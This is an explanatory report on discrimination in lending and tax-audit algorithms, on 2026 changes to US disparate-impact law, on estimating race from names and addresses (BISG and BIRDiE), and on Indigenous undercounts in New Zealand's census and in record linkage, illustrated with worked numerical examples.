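Each model approves 530 people who repay and 70 who default, so the lender earns the same from either if the loans are of similar size and price. Switching to model 2 reduces the gap in approvals from 20 points to 8. But it denies loans to 20 people in group A who would have repaid and gives them to 20 more people in group B who will repay. Supporters of the switch can argue that nobody was entitled to be assessed by model 1, and opponents can reply that the lender chose between the two models because of race.

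To search for alternatives, a developer fits many candidate models with different features, settings or random starting points, discards those that predict default too poorly, and compares the rest across racial groups. Race is used for the comparison but is not a feature of any model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a search within one type of model "vertical". It proposes adding a "horizontal" search across types, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and demonstrates the method on mortgage lending.

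*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to search for less discriminatory models themselves. A refused applicant rarely has the data to build an alternative model, and a company has little incentive to look for one that could be used against it. According to the paper, a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly every case where an algorithm has a disparate impact. No search can cover every possible model, so a legal duty would need a limit on the time and money a company must spend.

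US lenders already do some of this work. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Everyone they interviewed at a lender subject to fair-lending law described a dedicated team for preventing discrimination. These teams check whether any feature is an obvious stand-in for race, and some sort features into red (forbidden), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly connected to creditworthiness) lists. Models that set prices or decide approvals are usually also tested for disparate impact. Lenders vary widely in how thoroughly they search for less discriminatory alternatives.

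Black and colleagues found that inspections were the main reason lenders did this work. Financial regulators can examine a bank's models without waiting for a complaint, whereas the federal agency that handles job discrimination mostly responds to complaints from workers. The inspections leave out companies that only sell credit scores, because fair-lending law does not cover them.

Searching for a fairer model can also conflict with the profit test. If the fintech platform looked for the smallest gap in approval rates, it would tend to reject models that corrected its underestimate of Black borrowers' risk, because that correction lowers Black borrowers' approval rate. It would prefer those models if it looked for the best calibration in every group. The developer therefore has to decide which inequality to reduce before searching.

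### US lending law in December 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. From 1977, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, said that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Under the new regulation, a neutral lending criterion is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or harm people. This standard does not cover a model that overcharges women by accident.

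The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change mainly on the wording of the statute. The employment and housing laws in the Supreme Court's cases referred to the effects of a practice, while the credit statute prohibits only discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics. The agency also feared that lenders would consider race to avoid liability, or give up cheaper and more innovative methods because they could not predict the effect on each group.

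Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center cites an instruction in a 1976 Senate report that courts use Griggs as a guide to the credit law. Congress has since amended the law several times without rejecting the effects test. The CFPB replies that a statute's history cannot add words that are missing from its text.

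The Supreme Court has never decided the issue. In its proposal, the CFPB said that no court had made a specific holding on it. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2024 that every district and appeals court to face the issue had accepted the theory. Both statements may be true if courts allowed such claims without having to rule on a direct challenge to them. Courts now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so a borrower can still sue under the Act but must persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued to overturn the rule in May 2026, five months before the National Urban League's suit.

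In August 2026 the FTC, which has authority over some lenders, particularly in car finance, voted 2–0 to stop bringing any disparate-impact claims. It also stopped enforcing compliance obligations in three settlements involving car dealers, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The FTC said it would still pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

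The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that almost every policy affects some groups differently, and that a company can reliably avoid liability only by balancing its results by race. It adds that a disparity at an institution may originate elsewhere, and it criticises BISG for high error rates among minorities. The inframarginality example supports part of this argument, since an accurate and consistent lender can still have unequal approval rates. But the legal test already lets a lender defend such a gap by showing that it reflects creditworthiness.

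Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* replies that most algorithms are not designed to discriminate, so a test of effects is especially important for them. The fintech audit gives this argument some support, because the platform's prices favoured some groups relative to their risk and the auditors found no sign that anyone intended it. A law that covers only intentional discrimination would give the platform little reason to look for such errors. The FTC's complaint about BISG is harder to act on, because lenders cannot ask most borrowers their race, and nobody could have carried out the audit without estimating it.

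Lenders have also lost a way to help disadvantaged groups openly. The Act allows special purpose credit programmes, which can offer loans to people who would otherwise be refused or pay more, but the new rule prohibits for-profit lenders from selecting participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reported that in August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes.

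Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld that theory in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. Several states, including California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, have strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may break state law.

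In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and say they will keep enforcing protections against disparate impact. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had by then passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement in lending and housing.

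State law matters most for unsecured loans like those in the fintech audit, because the Fair Housing Act would generally cover them only if the borrower used the money to buy, repair or improve a home. For someone who borrowed to pay a medical bill and lives in a state without its own disparate-impact rule, the remaining option is to convince a federal court that the credit statute still covers unintentional discrimination.

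## Tax audits where race is not recorded

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race or use race to decide whose returns to audit. Yet in 2014 it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The IRS looked mainly for wrongly claimed credits. If it had looked instead for the largest amounts of unpaid tax, it would have selected Black claimants less often than other claimants.

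The researchers had to estimate race, as the online lending platform did with BISG. Their result is a range because different ways of using those estimates give different answers.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,627 ordinary audits that followed, and 71,878 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014. Random audits avoid the problem of selective labels because they reveal unpaid tax among people whom the IRS would not normally check.

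BISG calculates the probability of a person's race from two facts. The first is the racial make-up of everyone with the same surname. The second is the share of each racial group that lives in the person's neighbourhood. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all the groups must be scaled to add up to 100%.

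Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A taxpayer with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 100,000 white people. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the taxpayer is Black is 2.4/3.0, or 80%. In a neighbourhood with 3 of every 100,000 Black people and 8 of every 100,000 white people, the probability for the same surname is 1.2/6.0, or 20%.

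Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if surname and place are independent within each racial group. They often aren't, because relatives tend to share a surname and live near each other. If five Black households with this surname live close together in the second neighbourhood, BISG still gives each of them a 20% probability of being Black.

Elzayn and colleagues used a version of BISG that also includes first names. To check it, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where people report their own race when they register. The estimated probabilities were generally close to the true shares. Estimating race from addresses alone, which avoids the independence assumption, gave much the same racial gap in audits.

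### Two estimates on either side of the truth

Even accurate probabilities of race can produce a wrong estimate of the racial gap in audit rates. Suppose a researcher has data on 20,000 taxpayers, half with a 20% probability of being Black and half with an 80% probability.

| | 20% probability | 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Audits of Black taxpayers | 40 | 240 |
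| Other taxpayers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Audits of other taxpayers | 80 | 40 |
| All audits | 120 | 280 |

The true audit rates are 2.8% for Black taxpayers (280 of 10,000) and 1.2% for others (120 of 10,000), a gap of 1.6 percentage points. But the researcher sees only the probabilities and the total number of audits in each column.

The probabilistic estimator divides each audit between the groups according to the probabilities. It assigns 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 280 = 248 audits to Black taxpayers and the other 152 to everyone else. The estimated rates are 2.48% and 1.52%, a gap of 0.96 percentage points. This gap is too small because Black taxpayers in each column are audited more often than others in the same column, and the estimator does not account for that difference.

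The linear estimator fits a straight line through the audit rates, which are 1.2% at a probability of 20% and 2.8% at 80%, and extends it to 0% and 100%. The estimated gap is 1.6/0.6, or 2.67 points. This is too large because people in the second column face more audits than people of the same race in the first, perhaps due to lower incomes, but the method counts the whole difference in audit rates as racial.

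Elzayn and colleagues proved that, in a very large sample, the two errors are:

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Here D is the true gap, Y records whether the IRS audited someone, B records whether the person is Black, and b is the estimated probability that the person is Black. The first covariance is positive if Black people face more audits than others with the same b. The second is positive if people with a higher b face more audits than others of the same race. If the covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The linear estimate is the higher one if both are positive and the lower one if both are negative. If the signs differ, the true gap can lie outside the range. The proof also requires b to be calibrated.

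In the North Carolina data, both covariances were positive for taxpayers overall and for those who claimed the credit. Voter records from six other states gave similar results. For taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the researchers could not tell whether the second covariance was positive, so the linear estimate may not be an upper limit for them.

By the probabilistic estimate, 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of other taxpayers were audited nationally, a gap of 0.81 percentage points and a ratio of 2.9. The linear estimate was a gap of 1.34 points and a ratio of 4.7. The pattern was similar in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

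### Why the IRS audited more Black claimants

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports low- and middle-income workers. If the credit exceeds the income tax they owe, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. To claim for a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child in one of several specified ways and live with the child for more than half the year.

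The IRS conducts almost all its audits of EITC claimants by mail. It usually withholds the refund until the audit ends and generally denies the credit if the taxpayer does not reply in time. An audit can therefore cost an eligible family a large part of its annual income.

The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, but that explains only about a fifth of the overall racial gap in audit rates. At least 70% of the gap came from unequal audit rates among claimants. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, by the probabilistic estimate. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023).

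Black claimants had more unpaid tax on average, but Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underpayment.

The Dependent Database, an automated program that looks for people who do not qualify for the credits they claim, selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. Suppose Erin claims the credit for a nephew who lived with her for only five months and receives $3,000 too much. Frank hides most of his business income, which gets him a $500 credit and saves him $12,000 in tax. A program that looks for wrongly claimed credits ranks Erin above Frank, even though he owes about four times as much.

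The random audits found that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had claimed a child they were not entitled to. Some of the difference probably comes from the rules, because a man who lives with his unmarried partner and helps to support her child generally can't claim for that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Black people were underrepresented among those hiding the most business income.

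### Changing the goal of the search

The researchers simulated other ways to select claimants for audit, using the random audits as their population and keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%. They ranked returns by the amount of wrongly claimed credits or by total unpaid tax. For each ranking, one simulation used the true amounts, which the IRS could never know in advance, and another used a model's predictions.

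| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Predicting credit errors produced almost the same racial gap as the real audits, but predicting all unpaid tax reversed the gap. As with the hospital algorithm, changing the label had a large effect without using race.

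Prediction errors caused part of the gap, which was 1.96 points but fell to 1.08 when claimants were ranked by their true credit errors. The IRS uses birth records to check family relationships, and the father is missing more often from the records of children whom Black taxpayers claim. A father who is entitled to the credit can therefore look suspicious because the record is incomplete. When the goal was to find all unpaid tax, prediction errors had the opposite effect, and the model selected even fewer Black claimants than their true underpayments would justify.

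Ranking returns by all unpaid tax would also make audits more expensive. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. The new ranking would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost from about $33 to $345. Each audit would find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, which is much larger than the extra cost. But with a fixed budget the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits, and on these averages it would find less unpaid tax in total. It could recover some of the difference by auditing only the largest cases.

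A more modest reform would keep the existing share of business audits and rank returns by total unpaid tax within that limit. In the simulation, this reform still selected fewer Black claimants than the real audits did.

Supporters of the old goal can argue that withholding a wrong payment is easier than recovering unpaid tax later. Congress also watches the credit closely. The high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that no law requires the IRS to put credit errors ahead of other unpaid tax.

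### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) said its own research supported the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits, and said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. New EITC audits then fell by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS.

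Fewer audits mean less harm, but they don't make selection among claimants more equal. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audits by 53% without changing how it chose them, it would have audited 1.4% of Black claimants and 0.5% of others, and the ratio would still have been 2.9.

The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two trials of machine learning. One model would be tested against the Dependent Database at finding ineligible claims. The other would look for false business expenses, following the study's suggestion that auditing more complex returns would yield more tax and a smaller racial gap. The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing records of parents, but many fathers' records were still missing, particularly those of Black and Hispanic fathers. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap.

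Another problem is how the IRS measures an audit's success. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), from GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, explains that the IRS tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. If someone does not reply, the IRS denies the claim and counts the audit as a success. Suppose that of 100 audits, 40 find errors, 30 find correct returns, and 30 get no reply. The official no-change rate is 30%, but among people who replied it is 30/70, or 43%. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. An agency that plans new audits from past results may therefore target people who don't answer letters, whether or not they made a mistake.

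GAO also found that some risk scores had not changed since 2001. It made six recommendations, including calculating the no-change rate without these cases. In July 2026 its website still listed all six as open, although the latest progress notes were from January 2025.

That same month, the Trump administration placed the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave under an order ending federal diversity programmes. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that this probably stalled work on racial bias in audits. The IRS had promised to publish the results of its trials, but appears not to have released any figures on whether the new models reduced the racial gap.

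The IRS workforce has also shrunk by 27%, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. The agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Hood (2026) found in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers.

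Staff shortages and a rising rate of improper payments on refundable credits could push the IRS back towards cheap postal audits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. The agency is also using more AI, with 126 uses in March 2026, up from 10 in August 2022, according to a GAO count cited in PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. More accurate models could reduce errors caused by incomplete family records, but they would not remove the part of the racial audit gap caused by looking for credit errors.

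### When errors in estimated race follow the outcome

Most researchers who use BISG calculate a single figure instead of a range. Many use the probabilistic estimator, and others assign each person to the most likely race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) shows that the probabilistic estimator is biased whenever race affects the outcome among people with the same surname and address. If Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than white applicants with the same surnames in the same neighbourhoods, the estimator will understate the gap in approvals.

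Their correction, called BIRDiE, compares people with different surnames within the same area. Suppose that 20% of people with one surname are Black and the IRS audits 1.4% of them. For a second surname, the figures are 80% and 2.6%. If surname makes no difference to audits once race and area are known, only one pair of audit rates fits both facts:

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%

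The audit rate must therefore be 3% for Black taxpayers and 1% for others, a gap of 2 points. With equal numbers of people for each surname, the probabilistic estimator would give a gap of only 0.72 points. BIRDiE uses the same method with thousands of surnames. The linear estimator works similarly, but it also compares people across neighbourhoods, so it can attribute the effects of a poor area to race.

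McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race and party registration are on record. The true gap between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. The most common BISG method estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

BIRDiE's assumption fails if a surname affects the outcome directly, as when an employer rejects applicants because of their names. It can also fail when a racial category is very broad. Among Asian Americans, for example, people named Gupta tend to have higher incomes than average, so the surname predicts income as well as race.

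Many lenders and regulators use regressions to test for unequal prices. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied what happens when an auditor puts each person's most likely race into a regression. One effect is that each labelled group includes people of other races. Suppose an insurer charges Black customers $10 a month more than white customers. If 75% of the people labelled Black are Black, and so are 10% of those labelled white, the measured gap is 0.75 × $10 − 0.10 × $10 = $6.50.

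The second effect can widen the measured gap. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, where insurance may cost more for everyone. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. The gap between Black and white voters was $2.66 a month using self-reported race and $3.42 using estimated race. Mixing alone would have reduced it to $1.71. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger using estimated race ($2.27) than self-reported race ($1.74).

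These data may exaggerate the effect of location, because everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode has the same price. But the results show that an auditor can't assume that errors in race only hide discrimination, because such errors could also make an insurer fail a test it should pass.

### American Indians and Alaska Natives

BISG works worst for small groups whose surnames are common in larger ones. Suppose 1% of people with a certain surname are Native American. In a city neighbourhood where the same share of every group lives, BISG gives a Native American resident with that surname a 1% probability of being Native American. On a reservation where 300 of every 100,000 Native Americans and 1 of every 100,000 other people live, the probability is 3/(3 + 0.99), or 75%.

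An auditor who assigns each person to the most likely race would identify a Native American person living on a reservation but miss the same person in a city. If a bank treats reservation residents worse than city residents, the audit would overstate the gap for Native Americans as a whole. If the bank discriminates mainly in cities, the audit could find no gap. Census undercounts also make the population figures behind these estimates less reliable.

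The insurance study gives some idea of the size of the errors. It put everyone who was not Asian, Black, Hispanic or white in a group called "Others", with no separate category for Native Americans. Only 20% of the people the method labelled "Others" belonged in that group. The method correctly labelled 13% of those who did belong there, and labelled most of the rest white or Black. By comparison, it correctly labelled 65% of Black voters.

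The tax study has no estimate for Native Americans because it compares Black taxpayers with everyone else. Its method could in principle give a range for Native Americans, but a researcher would first need self-reported race for enough of them to check the probabilities and the signs of the two covariances.

### Asking people directly

Asking people their race would avoid the errors of inferring it from surnames and addresses, let people describe themselves, and identify members of small groups wherever they live. The main objection is that an organisation that knows people's race can use it to discriminate. For this reason, US law bars most lenders from asking. People may also fear that a later government will use the records against them, or that the records will be stolen.

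Refusing to collect race gives only partial protection, because anyone with a list of names and addresses can estimate it. Estimation also assigns people a race without their knowledge or a chance to correct it.

If answering is voluntary, many people won't. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the tax study, said that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the question optional, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*. Nonresponse can also bias the results. Suppose the IRS has audited 300 of 10,000 Black taxpayers. If 20% of those audited and 40% of the others answer the question, the replies include 60 audited people and 3,880 others. The measured audit rate is about 1.5%, half the true rate of 3%.

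A third option is to keep racial data away from the people who make decisions. Xin and colleagues recommend considering trusted intermediaries, which could hold the data and test an insurer's prices without telling the insurer anyone's race. The tax study used a similar arrangement in North Carolina. Treasury economists matched the tax and voter records in a separate, secure system and gave the other researchers only anonymous results.

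For large groups, a tax authority could combine both approaches by estimating race for everyone and checking the estimates against a smaller sample of self-reports. For Native Americans, it would have to rely mainly on the self-reports. With an audit rate of 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 Native American taxpayers would include about 50 audits and measure the rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. If Native Americans are 1% of taxpayers, a random national survey would need a million replies to include 10,000 of them, so the authority would have to seek them out, and it would need their trust to do so.

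## Indigenous people missing from official statistics

About a quarter of Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, did not respond to the country's 2018 census, compared with an eighth of the whole population. Stats NZ, the government's statistics agency, filled most of the gaps with other official records, which produced a usable count of Māori overall. But the data on iwi (tribes) were too poor to publish as official statistics, and an apparent increase in speakers of the Māori language was only a side effect of filling the gaps.

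Statisticians can estimate how many people a census missed, reconcile records that disagree about who is Indigenous, and get more information from small samples. These methods work least well for people who have little contact with government and for small groups that differ from everyone else.

### How an undercount affects a model

Developers and auditors rely on population counts, such as for the denominators of rates, even when their training data contain no census records. Suppose 1,000 Māori children live in a district and officials confirm that 50 of them have been neglected, a rate of 5%. If the census counts only 800 of the children, the rate appears to be 6.25%. A model that uses local rates as a feature would overstate the risk to these children.

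Auditors also use census shares as a benchmark. If Indigenous people are 15% of those a model flags and 10% of residents in the census, their share of those flagged is 1.5 times their census share. If their true share of the population is 12%, the ratio is 1.25, so in this case the undercount makes the model look more biased than it is.

Survey researchers weight respondents so that the sample matches the census. Correct weights can restore a group's proper share of the sample, but they add no information about the people who are missing from it. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of the Indigenous people who answer official surveys and 30% of those who don't. If a quarter don't answer, the true error rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. A test sample drawn only from those who answer gives 10%, however the analyst weights it.

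Stats NZ draws the sample for Te Kupenga, a survey of Māori wellbeing, from census respondents. Figure.NZ, which republishes official data, warns that the low Māori response to the 2018 census left many people out of the list used for sampling.

### The 2018 census

In earlier censuses, field staff delivered forms to each household. In 2018 Stats NZ instead sent most households a letter with an internet access code and supplied paper forms mainly on request. According to the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel, an independent review found that there were too few field staff, that some communities waited a long time for paper forms or said they never got them, and that Stats NZ printed only 4,800 packs in both Māori and English.

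| Census | Māori response | Total response |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| 2013 | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| 2018 (interim) | 74.3% | 87.5% |
| 2023 (interim) | 76.7% | 88.3% |

The 2018 figures include people whom someone else listed on a household form. Only 68.2% of Māori completed an individual form, which collects details such as language and iwi.

Stats NZ looked for the missing people in the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a research database that links tax, health, education and other records about each person, with names removed. It added about 20,600 people to households that had responded. It also added whole households at addresses that had not responded if, according to a statistical model, the address and list of residents were probably right. It could place another 357,300 people only in the small area where they probably lived. Including smaller additions, such as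 prisoners, these records supplied about 525,000 people, or 11% of the final count.

An interim estimate put the remaining undercount for 2018 at 1.4%, down from 2.4% in 2013. The 2018 figure was probably too low. RNZ (2024) reported a final response rate of 87.6% for 2023, almost 2% higher than in 2018. This puts the 2018 rate at about 86%, which implies a larger population than the interim estimate was based on.

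Stats NZ also had to fill in missing answers. It copied some from the 2013 census or other agencies' records. For others it used imputation, which means replacing a missing value with an estimate. The software copied the answer of a similar person living nearby.

Imputation goes wrong if people who respond differ from otherwise similar people who don't. Suppose 700 of 1,000 Māori residents respond and 25% of them speak te reo Māori, the Māori language, but only 15% of the other 300 do. The true share is 22%. Filling the gaps with respondents' answers gives 25%, and if the previous census had fewer gaps, the language appears to have grown.

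In its final report, the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel (2020) concluded that the apparent national growth in te reo speakers came from the methods used to compensate for the low response. It agreed with Stats NZ's rating of "poor" for these data and advised against comparing them with earlier censuses.

Imputation can also make results look too certain, because an analyst may see 1,000 answers when only 700 people answered. The panel asked Stats NZ to consider multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible answers. If the results vary widely between versions, the analyst knows not to rely on them.

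The worst loss was the data on iwi affiliation. Stats NZ could not reliably fill the gaps from its existing records or from neighbours' answers, which are a poor guide to a person's ancestry. Stats NZ rated the data "very poor" and withheld them. The panel said Stats NZ had therefore failed to meet its obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Iwi that were planning housing or language classes had to keep using figures from 2013.

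In 2021, Stats NZ and the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which represents iwi on data issues, published estimated iwi counts for 2018. The estimates were not official census counts, but Stats NZ considered them better than the 2013 data for most purposes, according to Waatea News' *Census iwi estimates salvaged* (2021).

### The 2023 census and its planned replacement

Stats NZ planned from the start to combine census forms with other agencies' records in the 2023 census. Newsroom's *Government looks for a better way to count Māori* (2024) reports that it aimed for a 90% response from Māori and reached 76.7%. The other agencies' records raised coverage of the whole population to 98.9%.

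The iwi data improved much more than the response rate did. *Admin data quality for iwi affiliation in the 2023 Census* (Vesty, Jose and Timutimu, 2024) describes how Stats NZ worked with Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data trust, to fill gaps with iwi affiliations from education and welfare records, which it had never used in official statistics before. Roimata Timutimu of the trust also credited the improvement to Māori involvement in decisions and question design, according to 1News (2024). She worked on the project, so her assessment is not independent, but Stats NZ did publish iwi data this time.

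In 2025 the New Zealand government announced that it would stop asking everyone to fill in a census form. Under Parliament's *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026), Stats NZ would publish an annual census from 2030, based mainly on administrative data, the records that agencies already hold. A yearly survey would grow to cover 60,000 households, with "tailored solutions" for Māori and other groups that are hard to count.

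One argument for the change is that the old method no longer works well. Stats NZ's *Report of the statutory review of New Zealand's 2023 Census* found that response rates were still hard to raise and had been expensive to achieve. Annual figures would also be more up to date than a count up to five years old.

Opponents doubt that the records are good enough. The Green Party pointed out that Sweden and the Netherlands replaced the traditional census using compulsory population registers, which New Zealand lacks. The Labour Party said officials had acknowledged that accuracy and coverage would fall in the first years. It also repeated a concern from Māori organisations that the new method could undercount Māori in a way that is harder to see and challenge. In 2018, unanswered census forms showed that a quarter of Māori had not responded. Under the new model, people missing from every agency's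 records would leave no unanswered form, so only a separate check, such as the survey, would reveal that they were missing.

By August 2026 the reform had stalled. Census figures help set electoral boundaries, so part of the change needs the support of three-quarters of MPs, and Labour and the Greens opposed it. *We may have a census after all* (Farrar, 2026) quotes a report that Stats NZ had indicated it would be too late to run a normal census in 2028, although the existing law requires one.

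### Estimating how many people are missing

Dual-system estimation uses two separate lists of the same population to estimate how many people are on neither. Suppose a census counts 700 people in a community. An independent survey then finds 500 people there, and 400 of them are also in the census. The census therefore caught 400/500, or 80%, of the people in the survey. If it caught 80% of everyone, the population is:

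N = 700 × 500 / 400 = 875

The two lists together contain 700 + 500 − 400 = 800 different people, so about 75 people are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. If another 100 people avoid all officials, the three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 875, but the true population is 975.

A milder version of this problem arises when some people are easier to find than others. In the next example, the census and the survey both miss people in temporary housing more often than others.

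| | Stable housing | Temporary housing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Census | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Survey | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| In both | 315 | 75 | 390 |
| Estimate | 500 | 500 | 897 |

Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 1,000, whereas estimating from the combined figures misses 103 people. Statisticians therefore divide the population by area, age and ethnicity before estimating, but they can't divide it by a characteristic that nobody recorded.

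Mistakes in matching cause the opposite error. If misspelt names hide 20 of the 400 matches in the first example, the estimate rises to 700 × 500 / 380 = 921.

In 2018 Stats NZ applied the method to the census and a list built from the IDI. The 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel thought the assumptions were reasonable, partly because the two lists came from such different sources, but noted that Stats NZ had not had time to test those assumptions fully. People who distrust the government may still be missing from both lists.

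From a follow-up survey, the US Census Bureau estimated that its 2020 census missed a net 5.6% of American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations, up from 4.9% in 2010. The net figure subtracts people counted twice or by mistake. Over the whole population the net undercount was about 0.2%, and the census overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.6%. The survey did not cover remote parts of Alaska, so it gives no error rate for many Alaska Native villages. The Bureau did not use the results to change the official counts.

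Dual-system estimation gives an estimate of how many people are missing, but not of their incomes, illnesses or debts. It can therefore correct a denominator, a weight or a benchmark, but it cannot supply training data. Stats NZ considered using a more elaborate model to create records for the missing people, but decided it lacked the time and computing resources.

### When records disagree about who is Indigenous

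Official records can also include Indigenous people without identifying them as Indigenous. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, compared public hospital records with what patients told interviewers in 2011 and 2012. The hospitals had correctly recorded about 88% of Indigenous patients as Indigenous. Some staff don't ask, some guess from a patient's appearance, and some patients prefer not to say. A person's recorded Indigenous status may therefore differ between records.

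Record linkage can bring together records of the same person from different files. If two files share an identity number, a computer can match the records exactly. Otherwise it compares names, birth dates and addresses, gives more weight to agreement on rare details, and links two records if the total score is high enough. The analyst then needs a rule for people whose linked records differ on Indigenous status. A common rule, "ever recorded as Indigenous", counts people as Indigenous if they are recorded that way in any linked record.

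Suppose a town has 100 Indigenous and 900 non-Indigenous residents. Each record correctly identifies an Indigenous person 80% of the time and wrongly lists a non-Indigenous person as Indigenous 1% of the time. If the errors in different records are independent, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Indigenous people identified | Others wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| One record per person | 80 | 9 |
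| Five records, Indigenous in at least one | 100 | 44 |
| Five records, Indigenous in at least two | 99 | 1 |

The "ever" rule identifies almost every Indigenous person, but nearly a third of the people it counts as Indigenous are not. Requiring two records that list a person as Indigenous works much better here, but it works badly for people with few records. It identifies only 64% of Indigenous people who have two records and none of those who have one.

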